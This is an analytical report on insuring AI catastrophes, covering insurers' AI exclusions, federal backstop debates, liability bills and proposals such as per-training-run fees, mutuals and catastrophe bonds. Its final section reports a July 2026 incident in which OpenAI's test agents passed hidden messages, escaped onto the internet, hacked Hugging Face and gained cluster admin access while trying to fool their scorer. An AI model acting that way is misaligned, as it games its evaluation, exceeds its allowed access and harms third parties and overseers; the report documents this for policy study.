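Insurers could add to what a developer can pay, but they offer very little cover for AI, and many are preparing to withdraw some of what their older policies provide. The Insurance Services Office, which drafts policy wording for much of the American industry, wrote a standard exclusion for generative AI that took effect on 1 January 2026. It wrote the exclusion for general liability policies, which pay when a business injures someone or damages their property. In April The Information reported that state regulators had approved more than 80 per cent of large insurers' requests to exclude AI damage from corporate policies. One insurer, W.R. Berkley, proposed to reject any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a business could lose its cover merely because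 a plaintiff alleged that AI was used.

Insurers do not have to use these exclusions, and AIG has said it has no current plans to apply its own. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal report, cites an estimate by the insurance broker Aon that more than 90 per cent of insured AI risk is "silent", meaning that policies neither mention nor exclude it. If a faulty AI system set fire to a factory, an ordinary policy might well pay. Marsh, the largest broker, has told insurers that exclusions would be a "backward step" and that it will advise clients to look for cover elsewhere. But the Insurance Services Office is considering further exclusions, including one for AI agents.

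The Geneva Association, the insurance industry body, found in 2025 that generative AI failed three parts of a standard nine-part test of insurability outright. One was the maximum possible loss, since a single flaw in a popular model could cause losses for thousands of customers at once. Insurers also cannot see which models a customer runs or how carefully it runs them. Past losses vary too widely to be a good guide to price. A chatbot's mistake cost Air Canada 812 Canadian dollars, while Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case.

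RAND's *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) examined AI incidents, American lawsuits, state laws and insurers' filings. Misinformation dominated the incidents and intellectual property dominated the lawsuits. This record can help an insurer price the risk of a chatbot making a false statement, but it contains little about mass deaths. RAND also identified five ways AI could cause losses to build up across several kinds of insurance at once. Insurers fear such correlated losses most. Kevin Kalinich of Aon told the Financial Times that insurers could not afford a mistake by one developer that led to 1,000 or 10,000 losses.

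Insurers that sell AI cover offer only small amounts. CSIS puts the highest limits at $25 million to $50 million per customer. OpenAI had reportedly arranged up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks by October 2025. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, says the biggest developers would willingly buy billions of dollars' worth, but that nobody sells that much.

| Resource or cost | Amount |
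|---|---|
| Munich Re's policy for errors by AI models | up to $50 million |
| OpenAI's reported cover for emerging AI risks in 2025 | up to $300 million |
| Liability insurance required at one American reactor site | $500 million |
| Anthropic's copyright settlement | $1.5 billion |
| Insurance and shared levy after an American reactor accident | about $16 billion |
| Anthropic's money on hand | about $131 billion |
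| 100,000 deaths at the average September 11 award | about $360 billion |

Anthropic warned in its prospectus, quoted in the National Law Review, that no single insurer, "and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", may have enough capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Companies have good reason to list every conceivable danger in a prospectus, since investors can sue over one that was left out. The limits that insurers offer are better evidence, and they also indicate a shortage of cover. Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that insurance did not fully pay for the copyright settlement. Anthropic has also given some indemnities with no upper limit.

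For the largest developers, insurance adds almost nothing to what victims could collect. Anthropic's money on hand is more than 400 times the cover that OpenAI reportedly had. The policies may do more good through testing, because insurers often simulate a model's errors before agreeing to cover it. OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly considered setting up subsidiaries to insure themselves. Such a subsidiary can set money aside for claims, but the money still comes from the developer unless an outside reinsurer takes part of the risk.

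### Government by default

Once a developer's assets and insurance ran out, victims would have no other company to turn to except their own health, life and property insurers, which might pay some of the loss. Public programmes such as Medicare and unemployment benefit would cover some costs regardless of what caused them. The federal terrorism programme would help commercial insurers only if the Treasury certified the event as an act of terrorism. Congress would have to pass a law to provide any further help, as it did after September 11.

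After a reactor accident that exceeded the Price-Anderson cap, the President would at least have to send Congress a compensation plan. No statute requires such a plan after an AI catastrophe. Yet a government that left the families of 100,000 dead with a fifth of what a court had awarded them would face enormous pressure to pay more. To expect it to give in is to assume a public backstop, for which AI developers pay no premium and accept no safety conditions.

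### The backstop dispute of November 2025

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, predicted something like this default in an interview with the economist Tyler Cowen on 17 October 2025 (*Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, Conversations with Tyler, 2025). Cowen began by saying that the government insures nuclear power, then asked whether AI companies would end up the same way. "How will you insure everything?" he asked. His description of nuclear insurance had been out of date since 1982, but he was asking about insurance against the harm that people fear from a technology.

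Altman replied that when something gets big enough, the federal government is in effect its insurer of last resort, as financial crises and the failures of insurance companies had shown. He expected AI's economic impact to be so large that the government would end up in that role for AI too. He added that he meant this differently from Cowen and did not expect the government to write the insurance policies.

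In 2008 the government protected people who had lent money to financial firms or bought protection from them. People living near a reactor, or being treated in a hospital that an AI agent shuts down, have usually lent the operator nothing, so Altman's example did not address Cowen's question. Cowen then said he thought a government insurer of last resort was inevitable but did not want an insurer of first resort, and Altman agreed. They moved on to the government buying shares in companies such as Intel without saying how an injured person would get paid.

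On 5 November, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, suggested that the federal government could backstop the company's investments in data centres. She was talking about financing, since a federal guarantee would have made it cheaper for OpenAI to borrow the large sums it needed to build them. The remark became a political problem for OpenAI, and Friar withdrew it within hours, saying that the word "backstop" had "muddied the point".

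The next day David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, wrote that there would be "no federal bailout for AI". He argued that the country had at least five major developers and that if one failed, others would take its place. Altman posted that OpenAI neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres. He also said that his remark to Cowen was about disasters such as a large AI-assisted cyberattack on critical infrastructure, not about rescuing a company. That explanation fits Cowen's question better than it fits Altman's examples, which were financial crises.

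On 18 November Elizabeth Warren (2025), the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, wrote to Sacks and Michael Kratsios, another White House official. She noted that OpenAI had asked the administration to extend a tax credit for chip factories to data centres, and to use the Defense Production Act for grants or loan guarantees. She thought the company might be deliberately entangling itself with the government and the wider economy so that officials would have to rescue it. OpenAI had lost $13.5 billion in the first half of 2025.

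Warren's five numbered questions were all about support for companies, including what aid the administration planned, whom it had met and how taxpayers would share in the benefits. Her suspicion was reasonable, since OpenAI had asked for loan guarantees, and governments have often broken promises not to rescue large firms once a crisis began. Sacks had a point about competition, because a failed developer's customers could switch to another developer more easily than a failed bank's depositors could do without their money. His argument is weaker if the developers fail together, for example because they have all borrowed to build data centres that nobody needs.

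### Rescuing a company and compensating its victims

Suppose a developer has $50 billion of assets left after an accident. It owes lenders $60 billion, and a court finds that it owes victims $140 billion. Nobody holds collateral, so the $50 billion has to cover $200 billion of claims, and every claimant gets a quarter of what they are owed. The government can protect the lenders, pay the victims, do both or do neither. If it pays either group in full, it takes over that group's claims and collects a quarter of their value from the developer's assets.

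| Government's choice | Lenders get | Victims get | Cost to the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| No public money | $15 billion | $35 billion | none |
| Protect the lenders | $60 billion | $35 billion | $45 billion |
| Compensate the victims | $15 billion | $140 billion | $105 billion |
| Both | $60 billion | $140 billion | $150 billion |

The second row shows a rescue with no extra compensation for victims. A rescue could also happen without an accident. If demand for AI fell short of expectations and a developer could not pay for its data centres, the government might protect its lenders. In the third row, the victims are paid but the developer is not rescued. It closes, its shareholders lose everything and its lenders lose $45 billion.

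The choice affects how carefully people behave beforehand. Lenders who expect the outcome in the second row have no reason to charge a reckless developer more. Lenders who expect the outcome in the third row do, because they would lose most of their money in an accident. The prospect of public compensation may still make potential victims and voters less insistent on safety, but it does not protect the people who finance the developer.

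In practice, governments often mix the two. Japan kept Tepco in business partly so that it could pay Fukushima's evacuees, and as a result Tepco's bondholders lost nothing. After September 11, families who accepted federal awards gave up the right to sue the airlines. If victims in the example gave up the right to sue the AI developer, their $140 billion claim would disappear and the lenders would collect the whole $50 billion, up from $15 billion. The public would pay $140 billion instead of $105 billion. A law that compensates victims can therefore partly rescue the lenders, even if it never mentions them.

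### The turn to liability in 2026

The Trump administration now talks less about bailouts than about making developers pay. In September 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent responded to researchers' warnings that AI might wipe out humanity by saying the government would not give AI companies a "liability shield". He accused the companies of wanting to shift responsibility for that danger to the public. *If AI is going to destroy humanity, Scott Bessent says hyperscalers* (Pringle, 2026) reports that he also blamed OpenAI's management for the July incident in which its agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Without a shield, victims keep their right to sue, but it is still unclear who would pay them if a developer could not.

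*Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that Bessent and Sacks both prefer existing liability law to new rules. On 9 October, after Anthropic disclosed a breach, the administration's new Super Intelligence Force told developers to report incidents at once and remedy "any and all harm", and threatened unspecified consequences for those that did not. Legal experts doubt that existing law is strong enough for this. Courts have few precedents on how careful a developer must be, and a model's behaviour depends partly on the customer who gives it instructions.

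Sacks has suggested that insurers could help enforce a voluntary agreement on safety controls that leading AI companies signed with the White House in September. If staff reported a danger internally, an insurer might in some circumstances refuse to cover the executives' personal liability. The risk of losing cover would give executives a strong reason to act on such reports, but a refusal could also leave less money for anyone who later won a case against them.

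On 7 October Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft bill called the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). That could matter a great deal in a catastrophe, because most of the victims might never have used the system that harmed them. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, have introduced a narrower bill. It would make developers and operators of AI agents liable for hacking incidents under both civil and criminal law, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026).

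An earlier draft by Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, goes further. Stone (2026), in *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability*, explains that it would allow strict-liability claims and bar enforcement of contracts that unreasonably limit liability, possibly including the 12-month limit in developers' terms. It would also make a developer and a business using its model jointly liable if both contributed to the harm, so victims could collect the full amount from whichever had the money.

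A New Jersey bill would make chatbot providers liable for injuries to users even if the providers had taken all reasonable care. Landes reports in *New Jersey Wants to Make AI Companies Pay $5,000 for Every Violation* that the bill passed its first committee on 19 October. But it covers injuries to users, so it would do little for people who caught a disease that someone else had designed with AI.

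Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, and federal bills not passed by early January 2027 will lapse with the old Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, has called for AI liability rules. Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act to expand safety incident reporting and add audits.

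Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, which would let a federal judge halt a model that posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) notes that no incident disclosed by the leading developers has yet done that much financial damage or caused widespread deaths. If a court held Anthropic responsible for a $1 billion accident, the company could pay for it from cash.

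No liability rule could collect enough to cover a much larger accident. Under strict liability, the developer with $130 billion would owe its victims $500 billion, but they would still recover only a fifth of that.

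## Proposals for a public backstop against AI catastrophes

Liability rules cannot make a developer pay more than it has. Several researchers therefore want the government to promise to cover the largest losses and to charge developers for that promise in advance. Cristian Trout proposed the most detailed scheme and also wrote the fullest case for copying nuclear insurance. He now works for a company that sells AI insurance, and in 2026 he led a second plan, under which more private money would go toward losses before the government paid.

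### A fee for every training run

Trout calls his scheme the AI Disaster Insurance Program. Every developer that trains a model with more than a set amount of computing power would have to join. The government would indemnify each developer against disasters too large for private insurers, and in return the developer would pay a fee for each training run.

The fee would rise with "effective compute", which is the number of calculations in the training run multiplied by a factor for the algorithms' efficiency. If a new method doubled what a developer could get from each calculation, the same run would count twice as much. A government agency would estimate the efficiency factor and the damage that various disasters would do, and a survey of experts would supply the probabilities of those disasters.

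Suppose a disaster would cost $1 trillion, and the experts put the chance that a particular training run leads to it at 0.1 per cent. The fee is the average loss:

0.001 × $1 trillion = $1 billion

A larger run with a 0.5 per cent chance would cost $5 billion. A $1 billion fee would have been about 6 per cent of Anthropic's revenue for the first half of 2026.

Trout prefers direct government insurance for developers to the terrorism programme's approach of reinsuring insurers, because direct insurance lets the government set the price paid by the company that controls the risk. He would also include an expiry date or a schedule for moving more of the risk to private companies.

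### How a fee deters without a payout

Suppose a developer with $130 billion is about to start a run that has a 0.1 per cent chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. Spending $200 million on precautions would halve that chance. The table shows what the risk costs the developer on average under three arrangements.

| Arrangement | Cost without precautions | Cost with precautions | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
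| Liability alone | $130 million | $65 million | $65 million |
| Indemnity, fee based on computing power | $1 billion | $1 billion | none |
| Indemnity, fee based on estimated risk | $1 billion | $500 million | $500 million |

Only the risk-based fee makes the precautions worth $200 million to the developer. A fee based only on computing power would discourage large runs, but it would give the developer less reason to be careful than liability alone, because the government would have taken over the liability. America's old indemnity for reactors had this flaw, since its price depended only on a reactor's power.

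Trout's scheme falls between the last two rows. Surveyed experts would estimate how likely a disaster is for a model trained with a given amount of computing power. Research that made such models safer would lower everyone's fee, but a developer's own precautions would lower its fee only if the experts also judged developers separately. Trout refers to individual fees but doesn't explain how the experts would set them.

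The $500 million saving doesn't depend on anyone receiving compensation. Trout describes his programme as a Pigouvian tax, which is a charge equal to the harm an activity does to others. A carbon tax, for example, can reduce emissions without compensating anyone for the damage from climate change. Trout's programme could in principle deter even a disaster that left no government able to pay.

For the worst disasters, the fee could amount to a ban. At the health department's value of $14.1 million per statistical life, the fee for a 0.1 per cent chance of killing all 342 million Americans would be about $4.8 trillion, and for a one-in-a-million chance it would be $4.8 billion. A small difference in the estimated odds could therefore determine whether a developer trains the model at all.

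Trout proposes spending the fees on public programmes such as safety research rather than saving them for victims. Saving them would help little anyway, because at $1 billion a year the government would need a thousand years to collect $1 trillion. If a disaster that expensive came in the third year, the government would have to borrow nearly all the money, as it did for Covid-19.

### Asking experts for the odds

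Developers know more about their models than government inspectors do, but they have an interest in understating the danger. Trout therefore proposes a regular survey, perhaps once a year, of independent experts and the developers. The government would pay respondents according to the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring rule that the behavioural economist Drazen Prelec published in 2004 for questions whose answers nobody can check.

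Each respondent answers a question and also predicts how the others will answer. The first part of the score is

ln(x/y)

where x is the share of respondents who gave the same answer and y is the average share that respondents predicted for it, using a geometric mean. The score is positive when an answer turns out to be more common than people predicted. The second part penalises poor predictions. For each possible answer, it multiplies the actual share by ln(predicted share ÷ actual share), then adds the results. A perfect prediction scores zero and any other prediction scores less.

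Suppose the question is whether a certain training run carries at least a 0.1 per cent chance of disaster. Forty per cent say yes and 60 per cent say no, while the average predictions were 25 per cent yes and 74 per cent no. (Geometric means need not add up to 100.) Everyone who said yes earns ln(0.40/0.25) = 0.47, and everyone who said no earns ln(0.60/0.74) = −0.21. A respondent who said yes but predicted only 20 per cent yes also gets

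0.4 × ln(0.2/0.4) + 0.6 × ln(0.8/0.6) = −0.10

for a total of 0.37.

This rewards honesty because people reasonably treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. An expert who sees a high risk expects more colleagues to say yes than an expert who sees a low risk does. The expert who sees a high risk therefore expects yes answers to be more common than the average prediction, and expects to earn the most by answering honestly. The argument holds if she believes enough others are answering honestly.

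A developer could still lose more from a higher fee than it gains from a good score. Trout suggests making the payments much larger, or ignoring a developer's answers when setting its own fee. Under the second option, a developer that understated the risk would help only its competitors. Developers could still collude to understate the risk, so Trout would fine collusion heavily, reward whistleblowers and ensure that independent experts greatly outnumber developers. But a developer might also be tempted to exaggerate the risk to raise its competitors' fees, which would distort the survey too.

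One advantage of the survey over inspections is that a developer could report that it sees a high risk without revealing secrets about its model. But the scoring rule rewards honesty rather than accuracy, so if most experts sincerely make the same mistake, the fee will be wrong and they will still get paid. Trout says that the few existing studies fit the theory and that the method needs more tests.

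### Matching the money for safety research

Safety research helps every developer, so each would like the others to pay for it. Trout proposes that the government top up their contributions using a formula called quadratic financing, which adds the square roots of the contributions to a project and squares the total. The government would pay the difference between that figure and what the developers gave.

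If four developers each give $4 million, the square roots of their contributions, in millions, sum to 8, and the project gets the square of that sum, $64 million. The government pays $48 million of it. If one developer gives $16 million and nobody else contributes, the government adds nothing. The formula sends public money to projects that several developers consider useful, and developers would favour research likely to lower their fees.

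A developer could cheat by giving money through several partners, or two developers could agree to support each other's projects. Trout acknowledges both dangers. They would be serious in an industry where the leading companies are few and all know one another.

### Punitive damages for near misses

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, proposes that courts charge developers for uninsurable risks after smaller accidents. Courts normally use punitive damages to punish especially bad conduct. Under Weil's proposal, as Trout describes it, courts would also award them when a harm that a company could pay for is linked to the risk of a harm too large for it to pay for.

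If a careless practice leads to 1,000 minor accidents for every $1 trillion disaster, a court could add $1 billion of punitive damages to each minor case. On average, developers would then have paid the full $1 trillion by the time the disaster happened. Like Trout's fee, this could deter a disaster whose victims nobody could afford to compensate.

Trout has four objections. American courts have never used punitive damages this way, and doing so might violate the constitutional right to due process. Minor accidents that reliably point to a larger danger may be hard to find. Courts would estimate the link between the accident and the larger danger case by case, with erratic results. And developers might respond to such unpredictable liability by hiring better lawyers instead of making their models safer.

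The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents was the kind of warning Weil's proposal is meant for, but a court would have to estimate how many such break-ins occur for each disaster, and nobody knows whether the answer is ten or ten million. An outbreak of a disease designed with AI might also come without warning. Trout's experts would face much the same uncertainty, but a survey would combine many opinions, and developers would know the price before they act. Weil's approach has the advantage of charging only companies whose systems have done harm.

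### The insurers' layered plan

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a backstop with several layers of private money. Trout works at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells AI insurance and would profit from a larger market. The company's customers must pass tests against AIUC-1, a safety standard that bears its initials. The paper also lists contributors from insurers, universities, Anthropic and OpenAI, who do not necessarily endorse every claim.

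Insurers call a loss catastrophic when it reaches hundreds of millions of dollars. Trout and colleagues expect private insurers to manage losses in the low tens of billions, though with difficulty. They classify anything above about $50 billion as "societal-scale" and think private insurers could not cover most of it. Examples include a widespread attack with a biological weapon, the collapse of critical infrastructure, and war.

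The $50 billion threshold is a rule of thumb. Trout's current research on a federal backstop covers disasters of about $10 billion or more. Insurers paid more than $50 billion after September 11, but they may not be willing to risk a loss that large again.

Under the plan, ordinary insurers would pay first and the government last. A mutual insurer owned by the developers would pay in between, as would investors in catastrophe bonds. The government would supply most of the cover for societal-scale disasters and could demand security measures, disclosure and premiums in return. It could also give insurers summary scores, which no private tester could produce, from classified tests of whether a model helps people build weapons.

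Trout and colleagues point to the Price-Anderson Act as a model in which the government pays for losses above the industry's layer of coverage. For large American reactors, however, the law now only requires Congress to consider paying. An AI scheme that copied the current law would not commit the government to cover those losses.

### When insurers and investors run

Much of the damage from a disaster can come afterwards. Trout and colleagues put the total cost of the September 11 attacks at about $150 billion in 2026 dollars, including $14 billion for lives lost and $42 billion for property damage. They attribute most of the rest to fear, which changed how people spent and travelled. Insurers added to the damage by withdrawing terrorism cover.

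They warn that an AI disaster with direct losses of about $100 billion could cost the United States several trillion dollars of GDP over five years. Insurers would exclude AI from coverage, companies would stop using it and investors would sell their shares. Since ChatGPT appeared, AI-related companies have produced about three-quarters of the returns of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies.

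This estimate is much weaker than the one for September 11 because it rests on comparisons with hypothetical cyber disasters rather than a model of an AI disaster. A total of $3 trillion would be 30 times the direct loss, while the total for September 11 was less than three times the value of the lives and property lost. AI's large role in the stock market could make the later losses unusually high, but nobody knows how high.

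The withdrawal could resemble a bank run. An insurer that would normally cover a hospital's AI system may refuse if its reinsurer pulls out. The hospital then switches the system off, even if it works well. Other hospitals take this as a sign of danger, and the supplier loses the income it needs to keep the system running. Together, these decisions can destroy a sound business, even though each is sensible given what the others are doing.

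A government guarantee could help if one company's model caused a disaster and frightened insurers stopped covering unrelated systems that produce $300 billion a year. If the government offered to reinsure those systems, insurers could continue to cover them, and most of the $300 billion would be safe. The guarantee might cost little, as the one for money-market funds did in 2008.

But Diamond's bank was safe to rescue because its project was sound. If all the other models share the fault that caused the first disaster, a guarantee keeps them running until one causes a second. Officials would need to find out quickly which systems were safe, as they had to identify the solvent banks in 1933. As in that year's bank holiday, they might reasonably shut everything down first and offer the guarantee only to systems that passed an inspection.

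Guaranteed insurance would also do little to stop a run by investors who had decided that AI would never earn back its cost. The government would have to support share prices or lend to the companies, which would be much closer to the rescue of developers that David Sacks ruled out in 2025.

To make a sudden withdrawal less likely, Trout and colleagues want insurers to immediately exclude the catastrophic AI risks hidden in their existing policies. Customers would lose cover but find out before a disaster, and could press for a replacement.

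### A mutual for developers

The mutual in the layered plan would be a non-profit insurer owned by its customers, so the leading developers would in effect insure one another. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, which Dattani (2026) wrote with Trout and another colleague from the same company, proposes that the mutual enforce safety standards, have developers review one another's incidents and pool their safety research. Members would have a reason to cooperate, because a careless competitor could cost them money.

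Developers might not join a mutual voluntarily. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, recommends requiring a few major developers to insure against catastrophes, preferably through one mutual. He would bar them from relying solely on subsidiaries that insure only their parent company. Under the arrangement Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes, if one developer could not pay for a catastrophe, the others would have to cover the remainder, so they might set up a mutual to protect themselves.

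Shipowners have long insured one another through mutuals, which cover about 90 per cent of the world's ocean-going tonnage and can spread the cost of one accident over thousands of ships. A mutual of five AI developers, each paying in $2 billion a year, would need five years without a claim to save $50 billion. A $50 billion accident in the first year would leave it $40 billion short, at a time when customers might be leaving all five developers. Such a mutual would probably be more useful for preventing accidents than for paying for them.

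### Catastrophe bonds

Investors could supply some of the money for compensation through catastrophe bonds, which insurers already use for hurricanes and earthquakes. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes a version for AI. Investors would put money into a separate legal entity, which would keep it in safe assets, and the developer would pay them interest. If an AI disaster met the bond's definition, some or all of the money would go towards compensation and the investors would lose it.

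AI Frontiers assumes that investors would lose an average of 2 per cent of their money a year and would demand 10 to 14 per cent interest because the risk is unfamiliar. At those rates, five developers paying about $10 million each could support bonds worth $350 million to $500 million. Even if the total grew to $3 billion to $5 billion, as hoped, it would cover at most 1 per cent of a $500 billion disaster.

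The bond contract also has to define a disaster. Waiting for a court to award damages would be accurate but slow. Paying after a measurable event, such as an AI system gaining access to more than a set amount of resources, would be faster, but the event might cause no harm. Paying when AI losses across the industry pass a threshold would avoid arguments over whose model was responsible, but would weaken each developer's reason to be careful.

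AI Frontiers would link the interest rate on each developer's bonds to an independent safety rating, so that safer developers paid less. But a developer paying $10 million a year would gain little from a discount. Investors like hurricane bonds partly because hurricanes seldom coincide with stock market crashes, whereas an AI disaster would probably cause AI shares to fall. Trout and colleagues note that investors would know much less about the risk than developers do. The bonds' main strength is that the money is already there when the disaster happens.

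### Staging the government's share

Other proposals differ mainly in which losses they cover. *Government-Backed Insurance for Artificial Intelligence Technologies* (Henson, 2025) proposes adapting Price-Anderson to a wide range of AI harms, including those from medical tools and self-driving cars. *Reinsuring AI* (Stetler, 2025) proposes requiring the leading developers to buy private insurance, having an industry pool pay for recurring smaller losses, and keeping federal reinsurance for extreme ones. Stetler's plan makes better use of government backing, because private companies can already pay for most car crashes and medical errors.

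CSIS recommends that Congress design a federal backstop now but introduce it in stages. The government would first build a database of AI incidents, so that the backstop is not authorized without such data. The database would collect voluntary, anonymous reports of routine problems and compulsory reports of severe ones. Meanwhile, state insurance regulators would agree on how broad AI exclusions should be and require insurers to state whether each kind of policy covers AI.

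The law would also have to specify in advance what counts as an AI catastrophe, how large the losses must be and who certifies the event. Otherwise, victims could wait years for courts to decide whether their losses are covered. The drug company Merck spent years in court over whether a war exclusion applied to about $1.4 billion of losses from the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack.

The fourth recommendation is to license independent organisations to check AI systems against safety standards. Connecticut has authorised up to five such organisations in a trial starting in July 2027. Fathom, the non-profit that developed this idea, sponsored the CSIS study. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that these organisations, unlike insurers, lose no money if they approve a dangerous system. The two approaches could work together if insurers chose the organisations that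 check the systems.

Insurance law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey doubt that AI needs special help. Insurers already pay some AI claims under existing policies, and both scholars expect a dedicated market to grow as it did for cyberattacks. CSIS replies that if they are right, the backstop would never pay out, so it would cost nothing. But free protection has value even if nobody claims on it, as Heyes argued about nuclear power, and it may lead developers to take more risks. The market Abraham and Sharkey expect may also cover a hospital's faulty software but never offer $100 billion of cover for a pandemic.

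### Subsidy, moral hazard and the right price

Critics suspect that a backstop would mainly benefit the companies. RedState's *Are AI Companies Warning Us About AI, or Negotiating With Government?* (2026) speculates that AI executives are stressing the dangers because they want protection from lawsuits that could bankrupt them. The article gives no evidence of a deal for such protection, but Hindustan Times reports that some industry officials have called for the government to provide a liability backstop. Trout himself thinks a badly designed backstop would "simply be a subsidy".

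He answers that taxpayers are already exposed to such disasters, and that a proper fee would make developers pay for that exposure. This is a strong argument for charging a fee, but the cheap reactor indemnity and free terrorism reinsurance give little reason to expect the fee to be high.

An indemnity priced too low would be worse than none, because the developer would gain less by reducing the risk. In the earlier example, halving the risk saved the developer $65 million under liability alone. If the government charged only a tenth of the right fee, the developer would pay $100 million, and halving the risk would save it only $50 million. The fee would have to reflect at least 13 per cent of the true average loss to encourage as much care as liability does.

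The government could avoid this problem by covering only losses above the developer's own $130 billion. The developer would still save $65 million by halving the risk, and any risk-based fee for the government's cover would add to that saving. The size of the fee would matter less, because even one that was far too low could not reduce the developer's incentive to lower the risk. This favours layered schemes, as long as the private layers are large and the developer pays into them according to its own risk.

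Setting even a roughly correct price would be hard. Estimates of the subsidy to American reactors differ widely, and reactors are much better understood than AI. Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage* reports no public demonstration that anyone can turn a model's test scores into a price for insuring it. The scores change with the test and the model version, and an insurer that runs its own tests is not an independent judge.

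Trout and colleagues reply that realistic tests can support a price before many losses have occurred, as test attacks do for cyber insurance. This is plausible for common errors, which testers can provoke and count, but much less so for a pandemic or a loss of control, which no tester can safely repeat. Trout regards predicting such losses as the critical challenge for a backstop. He wants researchers to compare several options, including requiring specific security measures instead of setting risk-based prices. That would make the scheme less dependent on a risk figure nobody knows, but leave regulators to decide what is safe enough.

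### Whether insurers make anyone safer

The private layers depend on insurers reducing risk as well as paying for losses. Insurers have done this in other fields. American insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to test electrical equipment for fire hazards, and its mark of approval became a condition of insurance. Insurers' records of injuries under anaesthesia later helped doctors develop safer methods.

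Cyber insurance is a less encouraging example. CSIS notes that it took about 20 years to mature and that insurers never developed a reliable way to check customers' security. According to CSIS, the legal scholar Daniel Schwarcz and the cybersecurity researcher Josephine Wolff studied that record and concluded that regulators should require standard incident reports instead of waiting for insurers to collect the data. CSIS ranks them among the sharpest sceptics of relying on insurers to regulate AI.

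Insurance can even make it harder to learn from accidents. Trout and colleagues cite evidence from cyber insurance that companies and insurers sometimes suppress investigation findings because a victim could use them in court. Ransomware cover may also encourage attacks by making victims more likely to pay.

Trout accepts that insurance often makes people less careful, but argues that it can still reduce harm when they were not careful enough to begin with, perhaps because they could not pay for an accident or because competition rewarded speed. His example, published by the Institute for Law & AI, is a homeowner who ignores how a fireproof roof would protect the neighbours. An insurer that covers the whole street has a reason to care about all the houses.

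Trout expects insurance to work best when catastrophes are rare, customers are few and large, and a single specialised insurer does not have to compete on price. Cyber insurance has many insurers competing for many customers, so its record is not conclusive evidence about AI insurance. But his strongest example is nuclear power, where insurers worked alongside a regulator that could shut down a plant.

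Deliberate misuse is even harder to insure. An insurer can require a developer to add safeguards, but Trout and colleagues expect that insurers will always struggle to control what criminals do with AI or to price the risk. Trout and colleagues also write that no institution can insure against human extinction, although charging for related smaller risks might help prevent it.

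## Whether any backstop could absorb a loss of control

Trout and colleagues write that no institution can insure against human extinction, yet they list loss of control among the risks that call for a government backstop. Both statements can be right, because "loss of control" is used for events of very different sizes. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) sorts these events by how much harm they do and how hard they are to stop. The mildest are fairly easy to contain and do too little damage for American security officials to count them as national-level events. Others do great damage and are difficult, though possible, to contain. The worst are permanent, and the playbook's example is human extinction. A permanent loss of control that people survive belongs with extinction here, because nobody could reverse either.

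### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack software. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each a copy of a model working on its own task, with fewer safeguards than the versions its customers use. OpenAI meant to keep the agents off the internet and out of contact with one another. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Agents stuck on such tasks found a way to leave messages for others, and then a way onto the internet. On 11 July they broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

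Two staff members of METR, an organisation that tests AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI examining the records. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), counts about 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 that joined the attack. The agents were mainly trying to find out how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. Many already had the answers to their tasks but believed the scorer would check how they had got them. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the break-in could not have raised their scores.

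Hugging Face found and stopped the activity on its own systems, as OpenAI acknowledged. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI tools, which refused because they could not tell a victim from an attacker. It then ran an open Chinese model on its own servers, according to The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*. The company cut the agents' access on 13 July, according to its timeline, which the blogger Dubach summarises. OpenAI didn't begin to stop the test runs until 19 July, after the agents had also gained administrator access to one of its research clusters. In late May, one of OpenAI's teams had noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet, but the people who handled a related fault in early July did not know how serious this was.

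Luck also helped, because by the morning of 12 July many of the agents had reached the end of their runs, including all the central coordinators that Wijk and colleagues identified. Agents that could extend their own runs might have continued.

OpenAI and Hugging Face bore the cost. OpenAI spent 3 million hours of processor time on its investigation. *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (Forlini, 2026) puts this at $4 million to $15 million, though some of it may have come out of OpenAI's existing research budget. OpenAI also paused some training, which probably cost it more. The agents reached a limited set of Hugging Face's internal data and several credentials, but Hugging Face found no sign that they had tampered with its public models, according to Legal IT Insider's *The five-day gap*. Hugging Face's chief executive asked OpenAI for $100 million of computing power and chose not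 to sue.

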